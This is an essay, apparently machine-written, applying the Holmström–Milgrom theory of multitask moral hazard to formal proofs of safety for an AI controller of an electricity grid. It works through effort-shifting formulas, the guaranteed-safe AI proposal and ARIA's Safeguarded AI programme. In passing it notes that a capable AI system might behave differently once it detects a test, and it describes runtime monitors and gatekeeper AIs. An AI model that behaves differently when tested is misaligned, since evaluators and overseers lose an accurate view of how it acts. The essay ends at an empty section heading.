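# Multitask moral hazard and the shift of effort toward what is certified

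## What a certificate covers, and who does the work

Multitask moral hazard is a problem in the economics of incentives that arises when a person's work matters in several ways and whoever pays for it can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measured part gives the worker a reason to move effort there and neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the problem its standard formal theory in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*. They introduced it with a dispute over school teachers, in which opponents of pay tied to test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the test. The same fear now comes up about AI safety, where a mathematical proof can cover one part of a system but not the others.

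Suppose a team has 100 engineer-days left to finish an AI controller for an electricity grid. Every few minutes the controller dispatches power, setting how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand as cheaply as the equipment allows. The team can prove that the controller's commands stay within fixed limits, and the customer has asked for that proof. The team has no proof that its computer model of the grid matches the real grid, that the sensors measure the load correctly, or that the control room screen shows the operator accurate information in time to act. A failure in any of these can cause a blackout.

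### The grid as a setting

The 100 days are invented, but the rest is close to real. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, is working with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's X laboratory, on an optimiser for the instructions that its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts Britain's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year and attributes part of the waste to operators keeping extra fossil-fuel plants ready because they do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout. University of Oxford engineers, arguing for a grid project of their own, say system operators are reluctant to adopt AI coordination because it lacks safety guarantees. If they are right, a certificate would open the market, and a developer would have a strong reason to get one.

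Researchers can already supply part of it. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to do the dispatch calculation, which is slow for conventional solvers because the equations of alternating current are nonlinear. The networks scored at least 95.8% on cost against a conventional solver and ran 40 to about 60,000 times faster, depending on the design. The researchers then proved upper bounds on how far the networks could break the grid's limits, on test grids of up to 793 buses (the nodes where generators, loads and lines meet).

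Control-room systems have also failed. In August 2003 a blackout spread over eight US states and Ontario. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, official investigators laid much of the blame on the utility FirstEnergy. Three of its high-voltage lines had touched trees and gone out of service, but a control-room alarm had failed, so staff did not know and took no action that might have contained the outage. A proof about generator commands would not have prevented the alarm failure.

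### Principals, agents and the chain between them

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal, and the party who does it and chooses how much care to take the agent. Here the grid company is the principal, and the developer that sells it the controller is the agent. Moral hazard is the problem that arises because the principal cannot observe the agent's effort and can reward only what it measures. The term comes from insurance and does not imply bad character. A homeowner with full fire cover, for example, has less reason to buy an extinguisher. The grid company can run the developer's proof through a checking program, but it cannot easily see whether an engineer spent two days or twenty finding out which sensors drift in cold weather.

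A certificate is a statement, by a third party or a proof checker, that a product has a stated property. The certified dimensions are the qualities the statement covers, and the uncertified dimensions are the other qualities that matter. For the controller, the certificate covers staying within the command limits, but not the grid model, the sensor data or the screen. Uncertified dimensions can still be measurable, and the grid company could, for example, pay for an audit of the sensors. But a buyer who relies only on the certificate learns nothing about the uncertified dimensions.

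Several parties between the public and the control room choose how much care to take. The regulator acts for the public, and if it accepts the proof as sufficient evidence, its inspectors avoid the harder job of asking about sensors. The grid company is the regulator's agent and the developer's principal. Once it has a certificate, it might cut short its own trials, in which the controller computes commands that nobody carries out and staff compare them with what the grid needed. The developer's managers decide how many days to pay for, and a contract that specifies a proof and a delivery date gives them a reason to staff the proof first. The engineers then divide up the 100 days under a manager who can tell whether the proof is finished but may not be able to tell whether the modelling was careful.

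The operator at the screen, an agent of the grid company, can question each command or let the controller run. Nobody rewards the operator for the proof, so the operator does not have the engineers' incentive. An operator who takes less care does so because they believe a safety measure has reduced the danger, which is called risk compensation.

One party can therefore take less care while the others take as much as before. If the engineers do as much sensor work as before but the grid company drops its trials because of the proof, the controller goes into service with less scrutiny than it would otherwise have had. A study of the engineers alone would miss this.

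### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof establishes that a system has some property, relative to a specification and a world model, for anyone who trusts the checker. The specification is the property to prove. In the work of Giraud and colleagues it is a set of limits on generator output, on voltage at the buses and on current in the lines. The world model is the mathematical description of the surroundings in which the proof holds. Theirs consists of the alternating-current equations for a network whose lines never change, with each load somewhere between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Write $f$ for the neural network, $X$ for the set of all load patterns in that range and $F$ for the set of operating points within the limits. The statement to prove is

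$$f(x) \in F \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Unlike testing, the proof covers every input. The researchers also ran their networks on 5,000 test patterns, and the worst violations were smaller than the proved upper bounds. Part of that gap may come from slack in the proof, and part from bad cases that the test patterns missed.

The verifier is the program or procedure that checks the proof. The researchers used αβ-CROWN, which takes the whole range of loads at once and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the output of each layer of the network. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. It can only check whether a given bound holds, so the researchers ran it repeatedly to find out whether any load pattern could push a quantity more than some amount $\nu$ past its limit. When the tool proved that none could, they tried a smaller $\nu$; when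 it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a larger one. The smallest $\nu$ with a proof is a ceiling on the worst violation. For generator voltages in one of their two designs, that ceiling was at most 0.1 per unit on every test grid, roughly a tenth of nominal voltage. A valid certificate can still permit a violation that a grid engineer would dislike, so the size of the ceiling matters as much as having a proof.

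People also have to trust the checker, but it can be simple because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, and people can read that much code.

The verification boundary separates what a proof covers from what people trust without proof. If demand on a cold evening reaches 105% of nominal, the proof does not apply, because $X$ stops at 100%. If a line touches a tree and trips, as in 2003, the equations no longer describe the grid. If a sensor reports a town's load as 80% of nominal when the town is drawing 95%, both figures lie inside $X$, but the controller's command is proven to be within limits only for the reported load and may be wrong for the actual one.

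Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, which the proof does not cover. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the proof holds relative to the model, then the system meets its specification for $n$ steps in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A controller that issues commands every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee for one day is $0.999^{288}$, or about 75%. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, it is about 97%. These are lower bounds, and the true probability may be much higher. Spending more days on the grid model would raise them, but spending more days on the proof would not.

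Engineers can also change the design so that a proof covers more of the system, but this involves a trade-off. Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. In the first, the neural network sets the generators and a conventional solver works out the state of the rest of the grid. The solver guarantees that supply and demand balance exactly, but the verification tool cannot analyze its iterations, so the proof covers only the generators' own power and voltage settings. In the second, the network predicts the voltage at every bus, which lets the tool check every limit in the specification. This design runs much faster and brings more of the grid within the proof, but it no longer balances supply and demand exactly. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system. They report the trade-off openly, and it does not involve neglect, but it shows that demanding wider proof coverage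 can change the product as well as the timetable.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal and its main funder

The plan to give AI systems certificates of this kind is called guaranteed-safe AI. Its founding statement is a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode the risks that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should provide a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or something comparable. The world model should include every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

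Their case rests on the weakness of testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. A capable system might also behave differently once it detects a test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. That is a good reply, but the benefit depends on the regulator actually challenging them.

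They also address what the certificate doesn't cover. They want monitors that watch the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that takes over if it is. For the grid controller, this could mean a program that compares predicted with measured line flows and hands control to a simpler dispatcher when the two diverge. Somebody has to build and maintain that program, and unless the customer pays for more time, the work uses up part of the same 100 days.

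The main funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, through a programme that Dalrymple designed. The plan included the electricity grid from the start, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) listed grid balancing first among possible early demonstrations. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed guardrails for a given application.

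The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a dedicated team to train specialised ones had become much less worthwhile. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical advisor. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from training specialised models to tools for modelling and proof. She also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs to the end of 2027.

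The programme's applications have also moved from physical systems to computer security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a total budget of £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight projects on proofs for production software and hardware. ARIA cancelled a planned second round for systems that join software to physical processes, although the first-round projects will run to completion and grid balancing is still a possible domain. A further call for proposals opened in September 2026. In its invitation to security researchers, ARIA (2026) says formal methods prove that a system's behaviour stays within its specification, a correct but limited claim. For the next year or so, the programme's lessons about certificates will probably come more from verified software than from power stations.

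Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants people to audit these carefully. They may not, because certifying one part of a product could reduce the care people take with the rest.

For the controller, the question is how the same team would spend its time with and without a proof to deliver. Suppose that without one, it would spend 60 of its 100 days on the grid model, the sensors and the screen. If it spends only 30 when it must deliver a proof, the certificate has caused effort shifting, a fall in effort on an unrewarded task because of a reward for another. If the customer pays for extra days, the team may still spend 60 days on those parts. It could even spend more, if writing down a world model reveals faults in the sensor data that nobody had looked for. If the team would have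 spent only 30 days in either case, the sensors may be in a bad state, but not because of the certificate.

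## The Holmström–Milgrom model of effort across several tasks

How much the grid team cuts its sensor work, if at all, depends on how much the proof earns the developer and on whether proof work makes sensor work harder or easier. Holmström and Milgrom's model includes both factors, so one can calculate how far effort shifts and how strongly the principal should reward the part of the job it can measure.

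### Effort, cost and pay

The agent decides once how much effort to put into each task. Two tasks are enough to show the problem, so let $t_1$ be effort on a task the principal can measure, such as the proof, and $t_2$ effort on a task it cannot, such as finding out which sensors drift. Together they bring the principal a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$ and the agent a private cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The cost is measured in money and covers whatever the agent gives up by working, such as rest, other projects or, if the agent is a firm, another engineer's wages. Each extra hour costs the agent more than the one before, so $C$ curves upward. The model does not require anyone to observe $B$, because pay does not depend on it. The grid company, for example, may not learn for ten years what careful sensor work was worth.

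Pay depends on a signal. For the measured task the principal sees $x_1 = t_1 + \varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_1^2$. An exact measure has zero variance, and an unmeasurable task amounts to one whose signal has infinite variance. The agent receives

$$w = \alpha_1 x_1 + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed fee and $\alpha_1$ is the reward strength, or how much the agent gains from one more unit of measured performance.

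A noisy signal makes the agent's income uncertain, which the agent dislikes. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a utility function under which the agent values an uncertain income at its average minus $\tfrac12 r$ times its variance, where $r$ is the agent's risk aversion. The variance of the pay above is $\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2$, so the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to be rid of the uncertainty, is $\tfrac12 r\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2$. If $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma_1^2 = 4$, raising the reward $\alpha_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the risk premium from 1 to 4.

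Effort does not change the risk premium. The agent therefore keeps adding effort to each task until a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

$$C_1(t_1,t_2) = \alpha_1, \qquad C_2(t_1,t_2) = 0.$$

Here $C_1$ is the marginal cost of effort on task 1, given what the agent is already doing, and $C_2$ is the same for task 2. The zero on the right is there because nobody pays for task 2. Everything below follows from these two equations.

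The principal's gain is $B$ minus the pay, and the agent's is the pay minus $C$ and the risk premium. Pay cancels when one adds the two, leaving a total surplus of

$$B(t_1,t_2) - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac12 r\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2.$$

The fixed fee only divides this total, so both parties want the reward strength that makes it largest, given how the agent will respond.

With a single task the answer is simple. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, derives it for a task in which each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal:

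$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}.$$

The term $c''$ is the rate at which the cost of extra effort rises. The best reward is weak when the agent fears risk, when the measure is noisy, or when $c''$ is so high that the agent barely responds to money. It is one half when $r\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c'' = 1$, and it rises to 1 when the measure is exact, so the agent collects the full value of every extra unit. On this reasoning, a buyer who acquires an exact measure should attach the strongest possible reward to it.

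### Care without a reward

Economists who model a single task usually assume that the agent does nothing without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is harmless with one task, because the effort the agent would make without incentive pay doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks, the assumption hides the problem, because a bonus for the proof could not draw the engineers away from the sensors if they would never look at a sensor without a bonus for it.

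Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, and need incentives only to go beyond it. Under a fixed wage, the agent works up to that limit and stops. This effort is unrewarded care, which the agent supplies without any explicit reward, out of professional pride, habit or interest in the work. The 60 days that the grid team would spend on other work if it had no proof to deliver are unrewarded care, and a reward for the proof can displace them.

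The assumption also means that an agent on a fixed wage does not mind how they divide their hours among equally tiring tasks, and so will follow the principal's wishes. A manager can simply tell salaried engineers to check the sensors first.

### A worked example

Take the cost function

$$C = \tfrac12(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + k\,t_1t_2 - b(t_1+t_2).$$

The last term makes the first hours of work pleasant, and a larger $b$ means more care taken without reward. The number $k$ describes how the tasks interact. If $k$ is positive, more work on one task makes work on the other harder, so the tasks are substitutes in effort, as would happen if the same tired engineers did both jobs. If $k$ is negative, work on one makes the other easier, so they are complements in effort, as might happen if work on the world model exposed faulty sensors.

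The agent's two equations become $t_1 + kt_2 - b = \alpha_1$ and $t_2 + kt_1 - b = 0$. As long as both efforts are positive, the solution is

$$t_1 = \frac{b}{1+k} + \frac{\alpha_1}{1-k^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{b}{1+k} - \frac{k\,\alpha_1}{1-k^2}.$$

| Interaction $k$ | Taste for the work $b$ | Reward $\alpha_1$ | Measured effort $t_1$ | Unmeasured effort $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
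| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

In the rows with $k = 0.5$, a reward of 1 leads the agent to do more of the measured task. That makes the unmeasured task harder, so the agent does less of it, which makes the measured task a little easier. This continues until effort settles at 3.33 on the measured task and 1.33 on the unmeasured one. The agent gives up one unit of unmeasured effort for every two units of measured effort gained. Total effort still rises from 4 to 4.67, so a manager who counts hours will see the team working harder. At a reward of 3, the agent puts no effort into the unmeasured task.

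With $k = -0.5$, the same reward raises unmeasured effort from 2 to 2.67. This is a spillover, an improvement in an unrewarded quality caused by work on a rewarded one.

Measured effort rises from 2 to 3.33 in both cases because its response depends on $k^2$, not on the sign of $k$. A principal who watches only the measured task therefore cannot tell from its improvement whether the rest of the job is getting better or worse, however long the record. To find out, the principal must observe the unmeasured task or some consequence of it.

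In the 1991 model, paying for some tasks draws effort away from the unpaid ones when the tasks are substitutes, but not when they are complements. Summaries of this literature sometimes omit this condition on $k$. For example, Prendergast (1999), in a widely used survey, writes that compensation on any subset of tasks will move activity toward those tasks and away from the uncompensated ones.

The effect of the reward also depends on the agent's taste for the work, $b$. With $b = 0$ and $k = 0.5$, the agent starts at (0, 0), and a reward of 1 produces efforts of (1, 0). The sensors get no attention either before or after the reward. An auditor who visited afterwards would find the same neglect that a strong reward causes in the table, but would be wrong to blame the reward.

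### How strongly to reward the measured task

Suppose the principal raises the reward just enough to get one more unit of $t_1$. The agent adjusts $t_2$ to keep its marginal cost at zero, which changes it by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$, where $C_{12}$ is the effect of one task on the marginal cost of the other and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 2 rises with $t_2$. In the worked example, the change is $-k$. The principal gains $B_1$, the value of the extra unit, and loses $B_2C_{12}/C_{22}$, the value of the unmeasured work it displaced. The agent's cost rises by $\alpha_1$, all of it from task 1, because the marginal cost of task 2 is zero.

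Against this stands the extra risk. To get the unit, the principal has to raise the reward by $C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}$, and each increase in the reward adds $r\sigma_1^2\alpha_1$ to the risk premium. At the best reward the gain and the extra risk are equal:

$$B_1 - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}} - \alpha_1 = r\sigma_1^2\alpha_1\left(C_{11} - \frac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right).$$

Solving for $\alpha_1$ gives the paper's equation (7):

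$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured effort, minus the damage it does elsewhere or plus the benefit if the tasks are complements. The denominator is the one-task correction for risk, slightly altered because the agent can respond to a reward by rearranging effort as well as adding to it. If the tasks do not interact, $C_{12}$ is zero and the formula reduces to the one-task case, so an unmeasured task that does not compete with the measured one is no reason to weaken the reward.

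Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the interaction term comes from the agent's cost, not from the principal's benefit. Two tasks can therefore be complements in value and substitutes in effort. For example, a proof about a controller's commands is worth more when the sensor readings are accurate, but this does not lead an engineer who is busy with the proof to check the sensors. It affects the formula only by changing the sizes of $B_1$ and $B_2$. The engineer's behaviour depends on whether doing one job makes the other quicker or less tiring.

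### Exact measurement

A proof measures its property almost without error. Unless it has a bug, the checker accepts valid proofs, rejects invalid ones, and gives the same answer when run again. In the model this means $\sigma_1^2 = 0$, so the principal can obtain any level of measured effort without paying a risk premium.

In equation (7) the noise appears only in the denominator. Removing it leaves

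$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

and the displacement term is as large as before. With $k = 0.5$ and $B_1 = 1$, the best reward is $1 - 0.5B_2$. If a unit of unmeasured work is worth as much as a unit of measured work, that is 0.5, half of what the one-task formula recommends. If it is worth twice as much, the best reward is zero. If it is worth three times as much, the best reward is −0.5, and the principal would do well to charge the developer for additional proof work.

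With $B_2 = 1$, the total surplus is 10 with no reward on the exact measure, 10.17 at the best reward of 0.5, and 10 again at a reward of 1, which is the reward given by the one-task formula. At a reward of 3, the surplus falls to 6. With $B_2 = 2$, the surplus is 12 with no reward and 11.33 at a reward of 1, so following the one-task formula is worse than offering no reward.

A charge for good performance is hard to enforce because the developer can leave part of the proof unfinished or not submit it. When an agent can freely lower measured performance, a principal who would prefer such a charge has to settle for zero incentive. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that it can be optimal to provide "zero incentives for a desirable activity even when perfectly reliable performance measures" exist. Holmström wrote more generally in 2016 that an agent's control over an accurate measure does not imply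 that the principal should use it.

His lecture also explains intuitively why the one-task reward is always too strong when tasks are substitutes. At that reward the agent already does the right amount of measured work, so cutting it slightly loses almost nothing on that task. The cut also slightly reduces the reward the agent gives up by doing unmeasured work. The agent was doing too little of that work, so each extra hour brings a real gain. In the example with $B_2 = 1$, lowering the reward from 1 to 0.9 raises the surplus by 0.06.

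Better measurement can even increase the harm from treating the job as a single task. Suppose $r\sigma_1^2 = 1$ at first, so the one-task formula gives a reward of 0.5. If better proof tools then make the measure exact, a buyer who relies on that formula will double the reward to 1, and unmeasured effort with $k = 0.5$ will drop from 1.67 to 1.33. In the case where unmeasured work is worth twice as much, the right reward is zero both before and after the improvement.

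Indifference to risk removes the correction in the denominator, just as an exact measure does. The displacement term remains, which answers the objection that a large developer with many contracts hardly worries about the risk in one of them.

### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first formal proposition covers the extreme case, in which the two tasks draw on a single pool of time. Their example is home remodelling. Homeowners suffer badly from delays and could easily write a lateness penalty into the contract, but few do, though commercial construction contracts often include one.

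Let $t_1$ be the contractor's effort on finishing in time, which the homeowner can measure, and $t_2$ the effort on courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot. (The paper numbers them the other way round.) The contractor's cost $C(t_1+t_2)$ depends only on total effort and is lowest at some positive total $\bar t$, the amount of work the contractor would do for a fixed price. The homeowner values both kinds of effort, but the job is worthless without some $t_2$, so the homeowner's benefit $B(t_1, 0)$ is zero for every $t_1$. Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract is then a fixed price with no reward for punctuality.

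With no reward, the contractor works $\bar t$ hours and does not care how they are divided between the two tasks. The homeowner can therefore ask for the most valuable division, which is worth more than zero. The surplus is the maximum of $B(\bar t - t_2, t_2)$ over $t_2$, minus $C(\bar t)$.

Any positive reward for punctuality leads the contractor to put every hour into it, because an hour of careful work is just as burdensome and earns nothing. So $t_2 = 0$, and the job is worthless to the homeowner. Even before subtracting any risk premium, the surplus is at most $-C(\bar t)$, which is less than with no reward.

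A negative reward makes the contractor ignore punctuality and put at most $\bar t$ hours into everything else. The homeowner could have asked for that division under the fixed price, so a negative reward cannot do better than no reward.

The argument does not depend on risk aversion or measurement noise. The result therefore holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, and a homeowner with a perfect record of the completion date should still pay a fixed price.

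In the worked example, a reward of 3 was needed to drive unmeasured effort to zero at $k = 0.5$. At $k = 0.9$, with $b$ raised to 3.8 so that the agent again starts at (2, 2), a reward of about 0.42 is enough. As $k$ approaches 1, the tasks become perfect substitutes and the reward needed to eliminate unmeasured effort falls to zero.

Holmström and Milgrom explain the commercial contracts by noting that commercial buildings are more standardized, so buyers can specify and check their quality. They give a similar account of factories, where piece rates are fairly rare and usually come with careful quality inspection. They also mention that the penalties may instead be missing because homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would void a deadline, so the pattern fits their theory but does not establish it.

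How far the proposition applies to a grid controller depends mostly on the assumption that the job is worthless without unmeasured effort. A controller with sensors that nobody on the team has examined may still work tolerably on most days, because the manufacturer calibrated them and the grid company maintains them. Equation (7) then applies, with its intermediate answers. The fixed pool of time also describes the engineers better than the developer. Engineers with exactly 100 days face something very like the contractor's problem, since time spent on the proof leaves less for the sensors. The developer's managers can hire, so an additional day of proof work need not take a day from anything else.

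### Measures that diverge from the goal

In the cases so far, the measure was accurate about one task and the trouble came from the other task. In 1992 the economist George Baker published a related result about a measure that responds to the wrong things. In his model the agent learns something before acting, for instance that extra effort today would improve the measured figure a lot but the principal's true gain very little, and works accordingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this fits their model if effort in each circumstance is treated as a separate task.

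Holmström's lecture gives a simple version of the model. The principal cares only about $e_1$, so $B = e_1$, but the performance measure is $x = e_1 + e_2$. The second activity is manipulation, which raises the measure but produces nothing. If the agent's cost is $\tfrac12(e_1^2 + e_2^2)$, a reward of $\alpha$ per unit of $x$ leads the agent to choose $e_1 = e_2 = \alpha$. The total surplus is $\alpha - \alpha^2$, which is largest at $\alpha = \tfrac12$. A reward of 1, which would be optimal if the measure were perfectly aligned, gives a surplus of zero because the cost of manipulation cancels the net gain from the real work. The example has no noise, and the agent is risk-neutral.

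More generally, let the true value be $p_1e_1 + p_2e_2$ and the measure $g_1e_1 + g_2e_2$. With the same cost function the best reward is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{p_1g_1 + p_2g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2},$$

and the surplus it produces is a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of what an aligned measure would allow, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $(p_1,p_2)$ and $(g_1,g_2)$. In the manipulation example the angle is 45 degrees and the fraction is one half. Making the measure more exact does not change the angle.

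Holmström uses the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo as an illustration. Sales were easy to count, and some branch managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that their customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

A milder form of the problem can occur with proofs. Suppose the grid company paid more for a lower ceiling on the worst violation of the grid's limits. The developer could lower the ceiling by training a better network, or by proving the result for loads between 70% and 90% of nominal instead of 60% to 100%, which is easier but much less useful on a cold evening. The checker would report the new ceiling accurately in either case. A careful buyer would fix the load range in the contract, but the developer might still choose a more convenient description of the lines. Each item the buyer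 adds to the specification brings the measure closer to the goal, but people, not the checker, have to find those items.

Baker's problem and the problem in equation (7) can occur together, but they need different remedies. A buyer whose specification rewards the wrong thing should rewrite it. If the specification is correct in what it covers but the proof takes up the engineers' time, improving the specification does not free that time.

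### Linear pay, one period and a known cost

Holmstrom and Milgrom call the assumption of linear pay seemingly ad hoc and defend it with their own 1987 result. If the agent works continuously over the period and can adjust to how things are going, the best possible contract is linear. The usual illustration is a salesperson with a monthly bonus target, who delays sales until the next month once this month's target is either safe or out of reach. A commission that pays the same for each sale gives no reason to delay.

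Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives another argument for linear pay. The principal knows the average signal that each level of effort produces but not how the signals are distributed around it, and judges a contract by the worst case consistent with those averages. Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the averages, so it is the same for all these distributions. Zuo proves that for every nonlinear contract, some linear contract does at least as well in the worst case, with any number of tasks. In the basic version each task has its own signal, correct on average, so the theorem is less useful for sensor work that produces no signal.

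Neither defence fits a certificate well. A developer does not sell proofs by the unit through the month, and the grid company will probably pay only for a finished proof. A reward paid only at a threshold affects effort in ways that equation (7) does not describe.

Even without thresholds, effort may respond less smoothly than in the worked example. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) studied a manager who oversees several projects, without assuming that small changes in pay always lead to small changes in effort. Under the best contracts in their setting, a small change in conditions can make effort collapse, and the manager tends to concentrate on too few projects. A buyer who expects to lose half a unit of sensor work for each unit of proof work could therefore be too optimistic.

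The model also covers only one period. Holmström and Milgrom think it suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, while a grid controller may run for decades. Neglected sensors can fail in year three and damage the developer's reputation, so concern for reputation would give the developer a late and unreliable incentive to do the unmeasured task. Holmström adds that career concerns can be strong enough to replace bonuses, though they also favour work that superiors can see. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) presents what its author believes is the first dynamic version of the 1991 problem, in which an investor cannot see what an entrepreneur is working on and pays a bonus for success.

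The most demanding assumption is that the principal knows the agent's cost function. To use equation (7), the grid company needs to know whether $k$ is positive and roughly how large it is, and it cannot learn the sign from the measured task. A mistake about $k$ matters more when the unmeasured work is more valuable. With $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 3$ and an exact measure, introducing a reward of 1 lowers the total surplus from 14 to 12.67 if $k$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 3, but raises it from 10 to 12.67 if $k$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 1.

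## How a certificate rewards effort

The formulas so far assume pay per unit, but a developer earns the reward for a certificate by meeting a set standard. Proving more than the contract asks for usually earns the developer nothing extra.

### The height of the bar and the size of the prize

With the cost function from the worked example, $k = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, an agent who gets no reward puts 2 units of effort into the proof and 2 into the sensors. Suppose the grid company offers a prize for a certificate that requires $t_1 \ge 4$, and that the check is exact.

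An agent who goes for the prize stops at $t_1 = 4$, because more proof work would raise the agent's cost without earning anything. With $t_1$ fixed at 4, the agent adds sensor work until its marginal cost reaches zero, so $t_2 + 0.5 \times 4 - 3 = 0$ and $t_2 = 1$. The agent's cost is −6 at (2, 2) and −4.5 at (4, 1); both are negative because the agent enjoys part of the work. Passing therefore raises the agent's cost by 1.5.

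A prize of 1 doesn't change what the developer does, because it is worth less than the effort needed to earn it. A prize of 2 moves effort to (4, 1). A prize of 200 does the same, and the extra 198 is profit for the developer that has no effect on the sensors.

If the grid company raises the bar to 6, an agent who meets it does no sensor work. Meeting it raises the agent's cost from −6 to 0, so the agent will do so only for a prize above 6. For a bar $T$ between 2 and 6, an agent who passes chooses $t_2 = 3 - T/2$, and passing raises the agent's cost by $\tfrac38(T-2)^2$.

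| Bar $T$ | Effort on the proof | Effort on the sensors | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.38 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Once the prize is large enough for the developer to seek the certificate, the height of the bar determines how much the developer neglects the sensors. Doubling the prize changes nothing, whereas under pay per unit, a reward strength of 1.5 brings proof effort to 4 and doubling it to 3 eliminates the sensor work. A buyer who worries about the sensors can reduce the neglect by lowering the bar, but gains little by reducing the prize unless the cut is so deep that the developer gives up on the certificate.

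The best bar is the one that produces the efforts given by equation (7). If a unit of either kind of work is worth 1 to the grid company, that bar is about 2.67. A prize just above 0.17 is enough to make the developer meet it, and total surplus is then 10.17, compared with 10 without a certificate. With a bar of 4, surplus is only 9.5, less than without a certificate. But if a unit of proof work is worth 2, a bar of 4 is best and raises surplus from 12 to 13.5.

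The size of the prize still affects which developers seek the certificate. Suppose several developers differ in $k$, with $b$ adjusted so that they all start at (2, 2). Passing a bar of 4 costs each of them $2(1-k^2)$. A developer whose tasks do not interact has a cost of 2 and keeps sensor work at 2. A developer with $k = 0.9$ has a cost of only 0.38, because it saves so much by cutting sensor work to 0.2. A prize of 1 would attract the second developer but not the first. It would also attract a developer with $k = -0.9$, who has the same cost of 0.38 but raises sensor work to 3.8. A modest prize therefore attracts the developers whose sensor work will change most, in either direction, and the buyer cannot tell from the certificates which kind they are.

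### Noisy checks and exact ones

A human inspector can make mistakes. Suppose the inspector sees $t_1$ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and passes the product if that sum is at least 4. An agent who aims for exactly 4 fails half the time, so the agent is better off aiming somewhat higher.

The width of the margin depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 10, the agent does best with a proof effort of about 4.8, which passes 95% of the time and leaves 0.6 for the sensors. With a prize of 200, the best proof effort is about 5.4, which almost always passes and leaves 0.3. With a prize of 2, the agent doesn't try, because the best serious attempt would cost 1.64 and succeed 57% of the time, for an expected prize of only 1.15.

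When the check is noisy, a larger prize leads the developer to put extra effort into the certified work as a safety margin, and that effort comes out of the uncertified work. An exact check removes the need for a margin, because the developer can run the proof checker before submitting and so knows that an effort of 4 is enough. With a large prize and a fixed bar, an exact check therefore takes less effort away from the sensors than a noisy one, so more precise measurement does not always make neglect worse.

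In return, the buyer gives up any incentive for the developer to do better than the certificate requires. If the contract sets a ceiling of 0.1 per unit on voltage violations, the developer has no reason to lower it to 0.05. A buyer who wants a safety margin has to write it into the specification, which makes the requirement stricter.

### A check that comes once a year

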